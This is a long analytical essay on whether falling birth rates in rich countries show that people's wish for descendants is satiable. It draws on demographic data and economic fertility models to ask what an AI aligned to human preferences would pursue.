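# Falling birth rates and rising wealth: do people want ever more descendants, and what would an AI aligned to them do?

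## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People in rich countries could raise many more children than their ancestors did, but they have fewer. Demographers call the historical change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Women in high-income countries now have fewer than two children on average, as the economist Charles Jones noted in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Every living person descends from people who used their resources to raise surviving children, so one might expect people to have more children as they get richer. The Econlib blog post *Who Wants More* (2007) calls the fact that they have fewer perhaps the biggest puzzle in evolutionary psychology, and the economist Robin Hanson remarked in *Future Fertility* (2009) that people could now leave more descendants than they do.

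The same fact also bears on what an aligned AI would do, meaning one that reliably acts on the preferences of the people it serves. If those people are content with two children when they could have had eight, the argument goes, they have no unlimited desire for descendants, and an AI acting for them would have no reason to fill the solar system with people, let alone other galaxies. This argument would rest on the actual choices of billions of parents, whereas most claims about what people would want from a very powerful AI rest on thought experiments. But people can stop at two children for many reasons other than wanting exactly two.

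### Wanting more, and wanting enough

Let *n* be the number of children a person has and *u(n)* the value that person places on having that many, ignoring for now what children cost and setting *u(0)* = 0. The person's choices between gambles define the scale. For example, three children are worth twice as much as one if the person is indifferent between having one for certain and tossing a coin for three or none.

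Someone with a scale-seeking preference keeps wanting more of something however much there already is. An example is *u(n)* = log₂(1 + *n*), which gives one child a score of 1, three children 2 and seven children 3. A linear preference is a stronger kind, in which each extra unit is worth as much as the one before, so *u(n)* = *n*. A satiable preference can be fully or almost fully satisfied by a finite, fairly small amount. An example is *u(n)* = 1 − 1/4ⁿ. For the larger numbers in the table, *n* counts descendants rather than children.

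| *n* | Scale-seeking: log₂(1 + *n*) | Linear: *n* | Satiable: 1 − 1/4ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 1,000 | just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 1,000,000 | just under 1 |

The first and last columns both show diminishing returns, with each child adding less than the one before. Only the satiable preference has an upper limit, however. Its value, 1 − 1/4ⁿ, never reaches 1, while the logarithm grows slowly but eventually passes any given number.

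The three people respond differently to a choice between three descendants for certain and a one-in-ten chance of some larger number, with none otherwise. The linear person gambles if the larger number exceeds 30, and the logarithmic person gambles if it exceeds 1,048,575. The satiable person refuses the gamble however large the number, because a one-in-ten chance of any number is worth at most 0.1 to them, while three for certain are worth 0.98.

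Jones found the same difference when he modelled how much risk from AI people should accept in return for higher consumption. Economists often use a family of utility functions with a parameter, γ (gamma), that sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1 the function is the logarithm. At γ = 2 it is a constant minus 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption, so a person who consumes ten units is only a tenth of a point of utility short of what infinite consumption would bring. Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Jones's summary. With log utility, large enough gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three chance of human extinction. With γ of 2 or more, the models justify much less risk, unless AI also makes people live longer.

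### How high the ceiling is

Value is bounded if it can never exceed some ceiling, and unbounded otherwise. The distinction is central to *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in MacAskill's series *Better Futures*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025. They put human extinction at 0 and the best future that humanity could feasibly reach at 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. A moral view is "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as mostly great, and "fussy" if it counts hardly any.

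One of their test cases is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all within our solar system and all free and wonderfully happy. Suppose that each of the roughly 10²² stars within humanity's reach could support as many people, for a total of 10³³, and that value depends only on the number of people. If value grows linearly with population, the common-sense utopia achieves one part in 10²² of what is possible. If value grows logarithmically, the utopia achieves a third (the logarithm of 10¹¹ over the logarithm of 10³³, or 11/33). If a few billion people are enough to come close to the maximum value, the utopia achieves nearly all of it.

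The effect of a ceiling on value depends on how high it is. The function *n*/(*n* + 10³⁰) can never exceed 1, but at a hundred billion people it is still close to zero, and doubling the population almost exactly doubles the value. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is a very small part of the total. The curve would then be practically straight over the range humanity can affect, making the view linear in practice. A view is easygoing only if it sets a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes.

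To be easygoing, such a view also has to subtract the bad things from the good before it applies the ceiling. If it caps the two separately, one star system's worth of misery among 10²² happy ones is enough to stop the future from being mostly great. The views that meet these conditions have the awkward implication that a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad can take an enormous future from worthless to nearly ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy.

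That conclusion is about what is good, but the argument from birth rates is about what people want, and the two can differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), poses a choice between the common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and otherwise extinction in a few hundred years. They report that their intuitions strongly favour the certain option, then argue that those intuitions are mistaken. An AI aligned to people's preferences might have to follow the intuitions anyway.

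MacAskill has since proposed a bounded view with a different rationale. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, he suggests that the value of an experience depends partly on how many very similar experiences already exist. Near-duplicates add less and less value, and the total value from each kind of experience is limited. But each experience uses up only a very small part of the range of possible kinds, and the first instances of a kind count almost in full. So someone who holds this view could still want an immense number of people, provided their lives differ.

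The ceiling on people's wants determines how hard it is for an AI to satisfy them. If modest resources are enough, many futures are good by their standards, and they lose little when someone else gets the rest of the universe. This leaves room for the kind of bargaining that Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines. If they always value twice the resources twice as much, nearly every future, including many that look marvellous, gives them only a tiny fraction of what they could have had.

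### Counting children

The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate (TFR), the average number of children women would have over their lifetimes if, at each age, they had children at the rate women of that age did in a given year. It combines the birth rates of women born in different years, so it describes a hypothetical lifetime. Completed fertility is the average number of children that people born in a given period have actually had by the end of their childbearing years.

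The TFR and completed fertility can disagree for decades. If every woman has exactly two children, but each year's mothers are on average a tenth of a year older than the previous year's, the same births are spread over more calendar time, and the TFR drops to about 1.8 for as long as the postponement lasts. Completed fertility is therefore the better guide to how many children people end up with, but it can't be measured until women finish having children, which for those born in 2000 won't be until the 2040s.

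Replacement fertility is the TFR at which each generation replaces itself, about 2.1 where child mortality is low. The extra tenth makes up for girls who die before they can have children and for the slight surplus of boys at birth. Even Population Connection's *The Case for Gradual Population Decline*, which welcomes smaller populations, uses 2.1 as the threshold. If the TFR stayed at 1.4, each generation would be two-thirds the size of the one before, and the tenth would be less than 3% the size of the first.

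The replacement rate of 2.1 follows from arithmetic and mortality, and there is no obvious reason why people's wishes should match it. *Replacement Fertility* (2024), a University of Chicago paper, traces the old fear of overpopulation to the worry that nothing keeps fertility at replacement, and closely links that fear to today's concern about decline. A TFR below 2.1 does not by itself mean that people want humanity to shrink, just as a TFR of 6 did not mean that they wanted it to triple.

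### The five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. People who wanted descendants without limit would turn extra resources into children.
2. They have not: as people grew richer, they had fewer children.
3. So the wish for descendants is satisfied at a small number.
4. Descendants are a fair test of the wish for scale in general.
5. So an AI aligned to people would not seek large populations.

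Premise 3 is an inference from premises 1 and 2, and premise 5 is an inference from premises 3 and 4. They are numbered separately because either inference can fail even when all the premises before it are true.

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in this form. Barnett comes closest. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* he observes that the desire to have children is becoming less common worldwide and that, apart from it, few people express any strong wish to add new conscious beings to the universe. He expects people with aligned AI to spend their resources mainly on their own consumption. But his aim is to cast doubt on the idea that aligned AIs would do more than unaligned ones to fill the universe with happy beings, and he does not argue from wealth and family size that the wish for descendants can be satisfied. Hanson supplies the second premise, but concludes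 from it that evolved instincts are responding wrongly to an unfamiliar situation. The vocabulary of ceilings comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who apply it to moral views.

The two premises need different kinds of evidence. The first is about what economists call an income effect, which is how people's choices change when they have more to spend and prices stay the same. The best test is a group of people who suddenly become richer while children become no more expensive for them, and lottery winners come close. The families of the rich and the super-rich are also evidence, but they are harder to interpret because people who earn a fortune differ from everyone else in more than money. The second premise can be tested against demographic data.

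The third is harder to assess because there are rival explanations. *The 2nd Demographic Transition*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, describes one in which better wages and careers make every hour spent on a child cost the parent more, so people might have fewer children while wanting them as much as ever. Econlib reports another from the economist Ted Bergstrom, in which evolution left men wanting more children than women do, and women have gained more say. In that case, couples negotiate the size of their family, and the result may match neither partner's wish. Economic models of what children cost, surveys of how many children people want, and research on which desires natural selection could have produced all help to distinguish these explanations.

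The fourth premise is important because people want many things, and a single scale-seeking wish makes the whole bundle scale-seeking. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point about AIs and illustrates it with a human example. A diver's need for oxygen is satiable, but a person who also wishes to keep improving the world has wants that are not satiable overall. Suppose someone's total utility is (1 − 1/4ⁿ) + *N*/10¹², where *n* is the number of their own children and *N* is the number of people in the world. On an ordinary income, this person has two or three children and never does anything about *N*, so their desire for descendants looks satiable. If they had the resources of a galaxy, they would spend nearly all of them on increasing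 *N*.

Whether real people are like this is open to dispute. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (2024), an introductory essay on the shapes of utility functions, speculates that human utility flattens over the familiar range but becomes linear at the extremes, once people have arranged their own surroundings to their liking and altruism takes over. In a discussion of *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, one participant expected that selfish desires would be quickly satisfied in a much richer world, so most resources would go to moral aims. The reply was that people today are already far richer than their ancestors and not obviously more altruistic. Birth rates cannot settle this disagreement. Surveys about how populous a world people would choose come closer, as do people's reactions to the hard cases of population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares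 populations of different sizes.

The fifth premise depends on what "people's preferences" means when an AI has to act on them, so no dataset bears directly on it. The preferences that count could be the typical ones or the most ambitious ones, and the people could be those alive now or the descendants of whichever groups keep having the most children.

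## How births fell as countries grew rich

The second premise holds almost everywhere as a description. Two centuries ago, women in most countries had between four and seven children, and nearly everyone was poor by today's standards. The world's TFR fell from about 5 in the 1960s to 3.31 in 1990. By 2024 it was 2.25, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the newest UN edition in late 2026. The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) reports that 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68% of the world's people, now have a TFR below 2.1.

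The true figure may be lower still. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick (2026) argue that global fertility is probably below replacement in 2026, for the first time. Ben Aris reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) that they put the world's replacement rate near 2.20, because more children die in poor countries. They also found that 37 countries with recent data had 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. The UN doesn't expect world fertility to fall to 2.1 until 2050.

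The argument from birth rates requires that rising wealth contributed to the fall in births, not just that the two happened together. The argument is also about descendants, whereas the total fertility rate counts all births, including those of children who die in infancy.

### Deaths fell first

The demographic transition usually runs in the same order. At first, birth and death rates are both high and the population grows slowly. Then death rates fall, mainly because more children survive, while birth rates stay high, so the population grows fast. Some decades later, birth rates start to fall too. Growth slows and eventually stops, but usually not until well after the TFR has reached replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

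Sweden has counted its births and deaths since 1749, so its records cover both the fall in infant deaths and the later fall in births. In the late eighteenth century about a fifth of Swedish babies died in their first year. By the 1870s it was closer to an eighth, but women were still having about four and a half children each. Births began to fall around 1880, and the main decline took about fifty years, bringing the TFR down to 1.7 by the mid-1930s. Most of Sweden's enrichment came after that. Over the next ninety years Swedes became several times richer, while the TFR went up and down between 1.4 and 2.6: about 2.6 in 1945, 1.6 around 1980, just over 2.1 in 1990, 1.5 at the end of that decade, nearly 2 in 2010 and 1.43 in 2024.

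South Korea's birth rate fell as far in less than half the time. In 1960 the country was poor and had a TFR of about 6. The rate was 4.5 in 1970, 2.8 in 1980 and below replacement by the mid-1980s. It kept falling, to 1.1 in 2005 and 0.72 in 2023. Along with growing wealth, a government family-planning campaign contributed to the decline. It began in 1962 and urged couples to have fewer children.

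Korean births have since picked up. The TFR was 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026), and Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) gives 0.95 for September alone. The statistics ministry credits more marriages, more people in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. Having more people in their thirties raises the number of births but not the TFR, which already allows for the number of women at each age. Marriages in September were 11.7% lower than a year earlier, so the recovery may not last.

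Korea's birth rate may have fallen so far partly because the country grew rich so quickly. In *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, the economist Claudia Goldin (2024) argues that some countries with moderate fertility in the 1980s now have the lowest in the world because they grew rich faster than their customs could change, and men and women came to want different things from family life. If she is right, two countries with the same income can have quite different birth rates depending on how fast they reached it.

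### Births and surviving children

In the seventeen centuries before 1700, the average couple had only about two children who lived long enough to become parents. The world had perhaps 230 million people two thousand years ago and about 600 million in 1700, which works out at 0.056% growth a year, or a factor of about 1.017 over a thirty-year generation. The average couple therefore had 2 × 1.017, or roughly 2.03, children who survived to that age. If women who lived through their childbearing years had five births on average, about three of the five children died too young to have any of their own.

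Demographers measure this with the net reproduction rate, which is the number of daughters per woman after allowing for early deaths. A rate of 1 means exact replacement. Doubling the rate gives roughly the number of surviving children per woman, as does multiplying the TFR by the share of children who reach parental age. The figures below are rounded, and the older ones are approximate.

| | Births per woman | Share surviving to about 30 | Surviving children per woman |
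|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, late 18th century | 4.5 | 55% | 2.5 |
| Sweden, 1870s | 4.5 | 70% | 3.1 |
| Sweden, mid-1930s | 1.7 | 91% | 1.5 |
| Sweden, 2024 | 1.43 | 99% | 1.4 |
| South Korea, 1960 | 6.0 | 85% | 5.1 |
| South Korea, third quarter of 2026 | 0.9 | 99% | 0.9 |

Over the whole period, Swedish births per woman fell by 68%, but the number of surviving children per woman fell by only 44%, after first rising. In Korea, counting only surviving children makes little difference after 1960, because most of the improvement in child survival had already happened. There too, women had only recently begun to average five surviving children.

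Parents before the transition had two surviving children because the others died, so the old figures are poor evidence about how many children anyone wanted. The period after children had begun to survive but before births fell is more informative. Parents then had more living children than earlier generations, and within a few decades they were having fewer births. Parents who wanted only two or three children would have responded this way, but so would parents who would have liked five and were put off by having to feed them all and send them to school. A fixed target of two or three also can't explain why the fall continued to 0.9.

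### Whether wealth was the cause

Births fell in France before England, the opposite of what their incomes would predict. The French decline began in the second half of the eighteenth century, roughly a hundred years before the English one. In 1800 England was clearly the richer country and was already industrialising, yet its women were having between five and six children each, more than their grandmothers had, while French women were having about four and a half. The French figure had fallen to around three and a half by the 1850s. England's lasting decline didn't begin until the 1870s.

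In the 1960s the demographer Ansley Coale set up the Princeton European Fertility Project to test the standard explanation. Its researchers divided Europe into several hundred provinces and dated when births within marriage had fallen by a tenth in each and did not recover. Outside France, most provinces reached that point within a few decades of each other, around the turn of the twentieth century, despite very different levels of income, schooling and urban growth. Infant deaths had not always fallen first. Neighbouring provinces that shared a language tended to change together, even where one was industrial and the other rural. The economic historians John Brown and Timothy Guinnane later objected that provinces are too large, since averaging over a city and its countryside hides economic differences that might matter. Their objection weakens the project's evidence against an economic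 explanation, but it doesn't explain why provinces that shared a language tended to change together.

Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg studied that pattern in *Fertility and Modernity* (2022), using measures of how much Europe's regional languages differ. Between 1830 and 1970, births fell earlier in regions whose languages were closer to French. Income-related conditions also mattered, since more educated and more urban societies had lower fertility throughout. But the timing of the decline followed cultural distance from France, whereas industry spread from England.

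It is harder to say exactly what spread. If people learned from their neighbours how to limit births, or that doing so was respectable, many of them may have wanted small families all along. If they picked up a new idea of how large a family should be, then their wishes changed and could change again. The first possibility fits the argument for satiable preferences quite well. The second makes the argument fragile, because wanting few children would then be a feature of a particular culture. The UN's account of the transition includes the rising cost of bringing up children and the spread of new attitudes and behaviour, but doesn't separate the attitudes from the behaviour.

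The mid-century baby boom poses a different kind of problem for the premise, because births rose as people got richer. In the United States the TFR went from a little over 2 in the late 1930s to more than 3.7 in 1957, during one of the fastest rises in living standards the country had seen. Births postponed during the Depression and the war explain only part of this, because women also had more children over their lifetimes, from about 2.3 each for American women born around 1909 to about 3.2 for those born in the early 1930s. Cheap housing credit contributed to the rise. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, cite research by Kearney and Lisa Dettling that links the new government-backed mortgages to earlier marriage and more births. This fits premise 1, which predicts that people who would like more children than they have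 will have more when their circumstances allow it. But these women stopped at about three children, and their daughters had fewer.

The oil states of the Gulf come closer to a controlled test. Oil raised family incomes there while few women had paid jobs, so mothers gave up little income by raising children. Saudi women were still having about seven children each in 1980, after a decade of extraordinary oil revenue. Sudden wealth neither shrank nor enlarged Saudi families in the short run, although families that large had little room to grow. Births then fell over the following decades, even though most Saudi women still had no paid work. UN estimates reproduced by the bank MUFG (2026) put Saudi Arabia's TFR at 2.27 in 2026, the highest of the world's twenty largest economies but only just above replacement. That figure includes foreign residents, so it probably understates the fertility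 of Saudi citizens.

In some other countries, fertility has risen or stayed high despite greater wealth. Kazakhstan's TFR was below 2.1 from 1996 to 2003, and the UN puts it above 3.0 for 2020 to 2023, after two decades in which oil and gas made the country much richer. Israel, also a rich country, has stayed near three. These exceptions show that economic development does not inevitably bring fertility down to two births per woman.

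Many countries have reached low fertility without getting rich. India's TFR is 1.93 in the figures that MUFG reproduces. Brazil's, at 1.59, is slightly below the United States' 1.62, and China's is 1.03, compared with 1.45 in Switzerland. (Such figures are partly projections, and the one for South Korea, 0.76, is already out of date.) Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found the recent fall concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. When they fitted a statistical model to 236 countries since 1950, the part of the trend that all countries share peaked in 1978. Since then separate national trends have driven the fall, and 219 of them point down. They concluded that none of the usual explanations, including income, housing and childcare costs, accounts for the pattern. That left changing preferences and norms, which they accept "more by elimination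 than by conviction". They also conjecture, more loosely, that modern life, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and that it now reaches countries that are still fairly poor.

### The reversal that faded

For about a decade, there was respectable evidence that birth rates rose with further development in the most developed countries. *Advances in development reverse fertility declines* (Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari, 2009), published in *Nature*, compared countries' birth rates with their scores on the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income on a scale from 0 to 1. Through most of the range, higher development went with fewer births, but above a score of about 0.86 it went with more. Later work by the same three demographers tied the upturn more closely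 to countries where men and women were fairly equal.

If this had held up, it would have suggested that people do use extra resources to have more children once they are rich enough, and that the long decline was temporary. But even then the effect was modest, and National Geographic's *Fertility rates climb back up in the most developed countries* noted at the time that Myrskylä did not expect fertility to rise back above replacement.

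That finding did not hold up. Its data ended just before the financial crisis of 2008. According to the UN, most of the small recoveries in birth rates ended around the time of the crisis, and rates began to fall in countries such as Australia and the United States, where they had been only slightly below replacement for decades. They also fell in the Nordic countries, which had been the model of equality and generous family policy. Sweden's rate dropped from nearly 2 births per woman to 1.43 in this period. Hampton Gray Gaddy repeated the analysis with another decade of figures in *A decade of TFR declines suggests no relationship between development and sub-replacement fertility rebounds* (2021), and the results suggested that the recoveries were unrelated to development.

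Some of the original upturn may never have meant larger families, because the TFR recovers whenever the postponement of births slows. Countries have also diverged since. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, a forecasting study from May 2026, groups example countries by their path since 2006. Portugal and Poland recover a little from very low levels, Germany and Slovenia recover more, Belgium and Canada fall again after rising before 2006, and Taiwan and Hong Kong end up lower than they began. The examples were picked by eye, so they don't show how common each path is. But Germany and Canada are both very rich, and their incomes would not have predicted their different paths.

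### Following women instead of years

Kearney and Levine follow women born in the same years, which avoids distortions from changes in when women give birth. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025), they found that childlessness had risen at every observed age and completed fertility had fallen. The NBER's digest of the paper, *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations* (2025), reports that in every country they studied, close to half or more of the youngest women with available data were childless at 30. Some of these women will have children later. But in the United States, each new group is further behind earlier groups in births by the same age, and Kearney and Levine find it hard to imagine that the youngest will catch up.

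Measured the same way, the United States seems a poor example of wealth reducing births. American women born in the mid-1970s averaged 2.21 children, slightly more than those born in the late 1950s. They had about as many as women born around 1909, whose childbearing years included the Depression, despite two generations of economic growth in between. In Japan, by contrast, the average fell from 1.87 children for women born in 1959 to 1.48 for those born in 1979, who spent their childbearing years in a slow-growing economy.

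Kearney and Levine conclude that prices and incomes can't explain the recent decline, and propose "shifting priorities" instead. They argue that parenthood has come to matter less in how young adults plan their lives, influenced by more demanding standards of parenting, the example of friends and colleagues, the media and the decline of religion. They cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 71% of Americans said that a career one enjoys is very or extremely important for a fulfilling life, and 26% said the same of having children. Their explanation relies heavily on the failure of other explanations, and there is still little direct evidence for each of its parts.

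If this explanation is nevertheless right, people are having fewer children because other things have become more attractive. They could still want more children than they have, just as someone who gives up the violin for lack of time could still want to play.

### What countries can show about the second premise

The long record does show that most people don't put descendants ahead of everything else they want. South Koreans in 1960 raised about five children per family on roughly a twentieth of today's average income. Their grandchildren could raise as many if they gave up enough other things, but hardly any do. People might still always want more descendants but regularly choose careers, free time and better schools for their first child instead, or they might be fully satisfied with two children. Either could produce the national averages we see.

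Country records are poor at isolating the effect of money, because Premise 1 is about extra resources with everything else unchanged, and no country has ever grown rich that way. Schooling, cities, pensions, contraception and jobs for women arrived during the same decades, and some of these changes meant that parents gave up more by spending time on children. The causal research on individuals that Kearney and Levine reviewed finds that a rise in income leads people to have more children, which is the opposite of the national trend. Both findings can be true if the other changes outweighed the effect of money. In that case, the fall in births would not show that people who were given more resources declined to spend them on children.

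A national average also doesn't show how people's wishes differ. A TFR of 1.5 could come from a country where everyone is content with one or two children, or from one where half the people have none and the other half have three. The second case is a serious possibility because so many women are now childless at 30.

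## Why few children need not mean a small wish for them

A pay rise gives parents more to spend, but it also makes children more expensive, because they take a lot of time and each hour away from work now means more lost pay. Economists split the response to higher pay in two. The income effect leads people to have more of most things they like, presumably including children. The substitution effect leads people to choose less of whatever has become more expensive relative to other things, which here means fewer children. If the substitution effect is strong enough, someone with a limitless wish for children could get pay rises all their life and have no more children, or even fewer. Premise 1 doesn't account for this rise in the cost of a child.

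The economist Gary Becker at first expected the income effect to dominate. His paper *An Economic Analysis of Fertility* (1960) treated children as durable goods, like cars and houses, that people acquire mainly for the satisfaction they give. Richer households buy much better cars but only slightly more of them. In the estimates he cited, a 1% rise in income raised the number of cars by about 0.3% and total demand for cars, quality included, by about 2%. By analogy, richer parents should spend much more on each child and have slightly more children.

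The data showed that richer families had fewer children. Becker suspected that they knew more about contraception, and among the couples in his sample who planned their families, higher income did go with more children. But the pattern continued after knowledge of contraception spread. *Fertility Theories*, a review by Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt (2010), reports that American wives of better-paid men had fewer children in every generation born between 1826 and 1960. For most of the nineteenth-century generations, a 10% higher income went with 3 to 5% fewer children. For women born in the late 1950s, who had the pill, it still went with about 2% fewer.

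Becker also argued that a child costs rich parents no more than poor ones, and that the rich spend more because they choose to, just as they choose more expensive cars. In a footnote he conceded that rich parents might put a higher value on their time, and that exception became the leading explanation for why richer people have fewer children.

### A parent who always wants more and stops at two

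A small model shows how much the price of time can hide. Let *c* be a parent's consumption and *n* the number of children. Let *w* be what the parent would earn over a lifetime of full-time work, τ (tau) the share of the parent's time that each child takes, and *A* any wealth the parent did not earn. The parent chooses *c* and *n* to maximise

ln *c* + β ln *n*, subject to *c* + τ*wn* = *w* + *A*.

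The right-hand side of the second expression is what the parent could consume without children, and each child uses up τ*w* of it in lost earnings. The number β (beta) sets how much children matter relative to consumption. Because the value of children is logarithmic, the wish for them has no upper limit.

The parent does best when a little more money would add as much value spent on children as on consumption. An extra dollar of consumption adds 1/*c*. An extra dollar spent on children pays for 1/(τ*w*) of a child, and each whole child adds about β/*n*, so the dollar adds β/(τ*wn*). Setting the two equal gives τ*wn* = β*c*. Substituting that into the budget gives

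*n* = [β/(1 + β)] · (*w* + *A*)/(τ*w*).

Suppose β is 0.25, each child takes a tenth of the parent's time, and there is no unearned wealth. The parent then devotes a fifth of all resources to children, and each child costs a tenth, so *n* is 2. A parent who earns ten times as much also has two children, because the income and substitution effects exactly offset each other. If pay doubled and the price of a child stayed the same, this parent would have four children, but the price doubles too, so the number stays at two.

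Unearned wealth has no such offset. If the same parent receives a windfall of ten times lifetime earnings and can hire care at their own hourly wage, the formula gives 22 children. A parent who can't hire care has time for at most ten.

We can model a parent whose wish for children is satiable by replacing β ln *n* with 1.44 × (1 − 1/4ⁿ). The multiplier 1.44 makes this parent also choose two children when there is no windfall. This parent, too, has exactly two at every wage. The fractions in the table are best read as averages over many similar parents.

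| Windfall, as a multiple of lifetime earnings | No ceiling, can hire care | No ceiling, can't hire care | Satiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 22 | 10 | 3.9 |

No record of wages and births, however long, could distinguish these parents. A large windfall could, but a small one barely separates them, which matters for interpreting studies of lottery winners. The satiable parent also has more children after a windfall, and nearly doubles the family after the largest one, because with that much money, further consumption is worth so little that even a faint wish for a fourth child is worth paying for. Some extra births after a windfall are therefore weak evidence of a scale-seeking preference, and the number of extra births is more informative.

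The model can't explain why childlessness has risen, a limitation that matters for rich countries today. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the parent without a ceiling would give up almost anything to avoid having no children.

### What makes births fall

In the model so far, higher pay leaves births unchanged, but historically births fell as pay rose. Jones and colleagues examined the main economic theories to find which assumptions produce a fall, and the simplest ones do not. For instance, if the cost of a child includes food and clothing as well as the parent's time, the logarithmic model predicts that births rise with pay. If those goods cost a poor parent as much as the lost time does, that parent has one child, while someone paid ten times as much has 1.8, because the goods are a small expense relative to their pay.

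Nearly all the theories that can explain why people with higher incomes have fewer children assume that raising children takes the parents' own time, which looks doubtful for high earners who can hire help. Theories that start from differences in pay, rather than in how much people want children, generally also need consumption and children to be good substitutes, meaning that when children become 10% more expensive relative to consumption, parents cut the ratio of children to consumption by more than 10%. Jones and colleagues found that direct estimates of how readily parents substitute between the two were lacking.

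In the model where children take only time and parents have no unearned wealth, how readily parents substitute consumption for children depends on how quickly consumption loses its value. When pay doubles, parents give up twice as much consumption for each child, but each unit of consumption is worth less to them once they are richer. With logarithmic utility, the two changes cancel. If consumption loses its value more slowly than that, the sacrifice grows and births fall, and if it loses its value faster, births rise. The shape of the wish for children affects how far births move but not whether they rise or fall.

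Two of the versions in *Fertility Theories* illustrate with numbers that having few children need not mean a small wish for them. As in Charles Jones's models of AI risk, a higher γ means that extra units lose value faster.

In one version, consumption and children have the same γ of 0.75, so the value of *n* children is proportional to the fourth root of *n* and has no ceiling. In the other, each extra unit of consumption is worth as much as the last (γ = 0) and children have a γ of 3, so the value of *n* children is a constant minus a term proportional to 1/*n*², which gives it a low ceiling. In both versions, a 10% rise in pay cuts births by roughly 3%, close to the figure in the American records.

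A windfall equal to lifetime earnings would distinguish the two parents, because the first would have twice as many children and the second would have no more than before. This test assumes that extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more. For someone to whom that didn't apply, a windfall wouldn't change the number of children they had, whatever their wish for children looked like. But the assumption is fairly safe, since people do seem to get less out of each extra dollar as they grow richer.

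### Spending more on each child

Rich parents also pay for more than time. Becker used "quality" for whatever parents buy when they spend more on a child, such as a separate bedroom, music lessons or a private college, and he took care to add that he did not mean moral worth. Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, a paper first published in 1973, showed how such spending can reduce the number of children. Their family faces the budget

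*I* = *nq*π + *y*π_y,

where *I* is income, *n* the number of children, *q* the quality of each, π the price of one unit of quality for one child, *y* everything else the family buys and π_y its price. The important feature is that *n* and *q* are multiplied together. One more child of the same quality costs *q*π, and one more unit of quality for every child costs *n*π, so each choice sets the price of the other.

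If a family has two children with a quality of 10 each, and the price of a unit of quality, π, is 1, a third child of the same quality costs 10. If the family gets richer and raises its standard to 30, a third child costs 30, even though π hasn't changed. Becker and Lewis considered parents who, if the cost of another child stayed fixed, would use more income to raise quality and have the same number of children. But raising quality makes another child more expensive, so they have fewer. Someone who looked only at income and births would wrongly conclude that money had weakened their wish for children. Becker and Lewis's paper also corrected Becker's earlier claim about prices. Another child does cost the rich more, because they choose higher quality for each child.

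The idea is popular, but when Jones and colleagues added quality to the logarithmic model, they found that richer parents bought more of it without having fewer children. Births do fall as wages rise if children also have some quality before their parents spend anything, from innate ability or free schooling. Suppose each child takes a twentieth of a parent's time, and the parent maximises ln *c* + 0.25 ln *n* + 0.125 ln *q*. Below a certain wage, parents rely on the free schooling and have four children. At twice that wage, they pay for extra education and average 2.7 children. At ten times that wage, they average 2.1. At all these wages, they devote a fifth of their resources to children, and their wish for more children has no upper limit.

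This model gives a demographic transition of about the right size, but fertility levels off at two children per woman. A fall to less than one, as in South Korea, would take a further change, perhaps in how much schooling parents think a child needs.

Evidence that parents face this trade-off is mixed. Researchers have used twin births, which give a family a child it hadn't planned, to see whether the other children lose out. According to Jones and colleagues, the losses were greater in India and rural China than in Israel and Norway, possibly because good public schools protect children in large families. If so, the trade-off helps explain the fall in births in poor countries more than the continuing fall in rich ones.

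### When children paid their way

Children once repaid part of what they cost by working on the farm or bringing home wages and, in places without pensions or safe savings, by supporting their parents in old age. Becker therefore defined the cost of a child as the money and time parents spend, minus what the child later gives back.

In the model, the parent who stops at two would have five children if each child repaid 60% of its cost, because the net cost per child would fall from 10% of lifetime earnings to 4%. If compulsory schooling and a state pension then ended the repayments, the same parent would have two. Births would fall by 60% even though the parent's wish for children had not changed.

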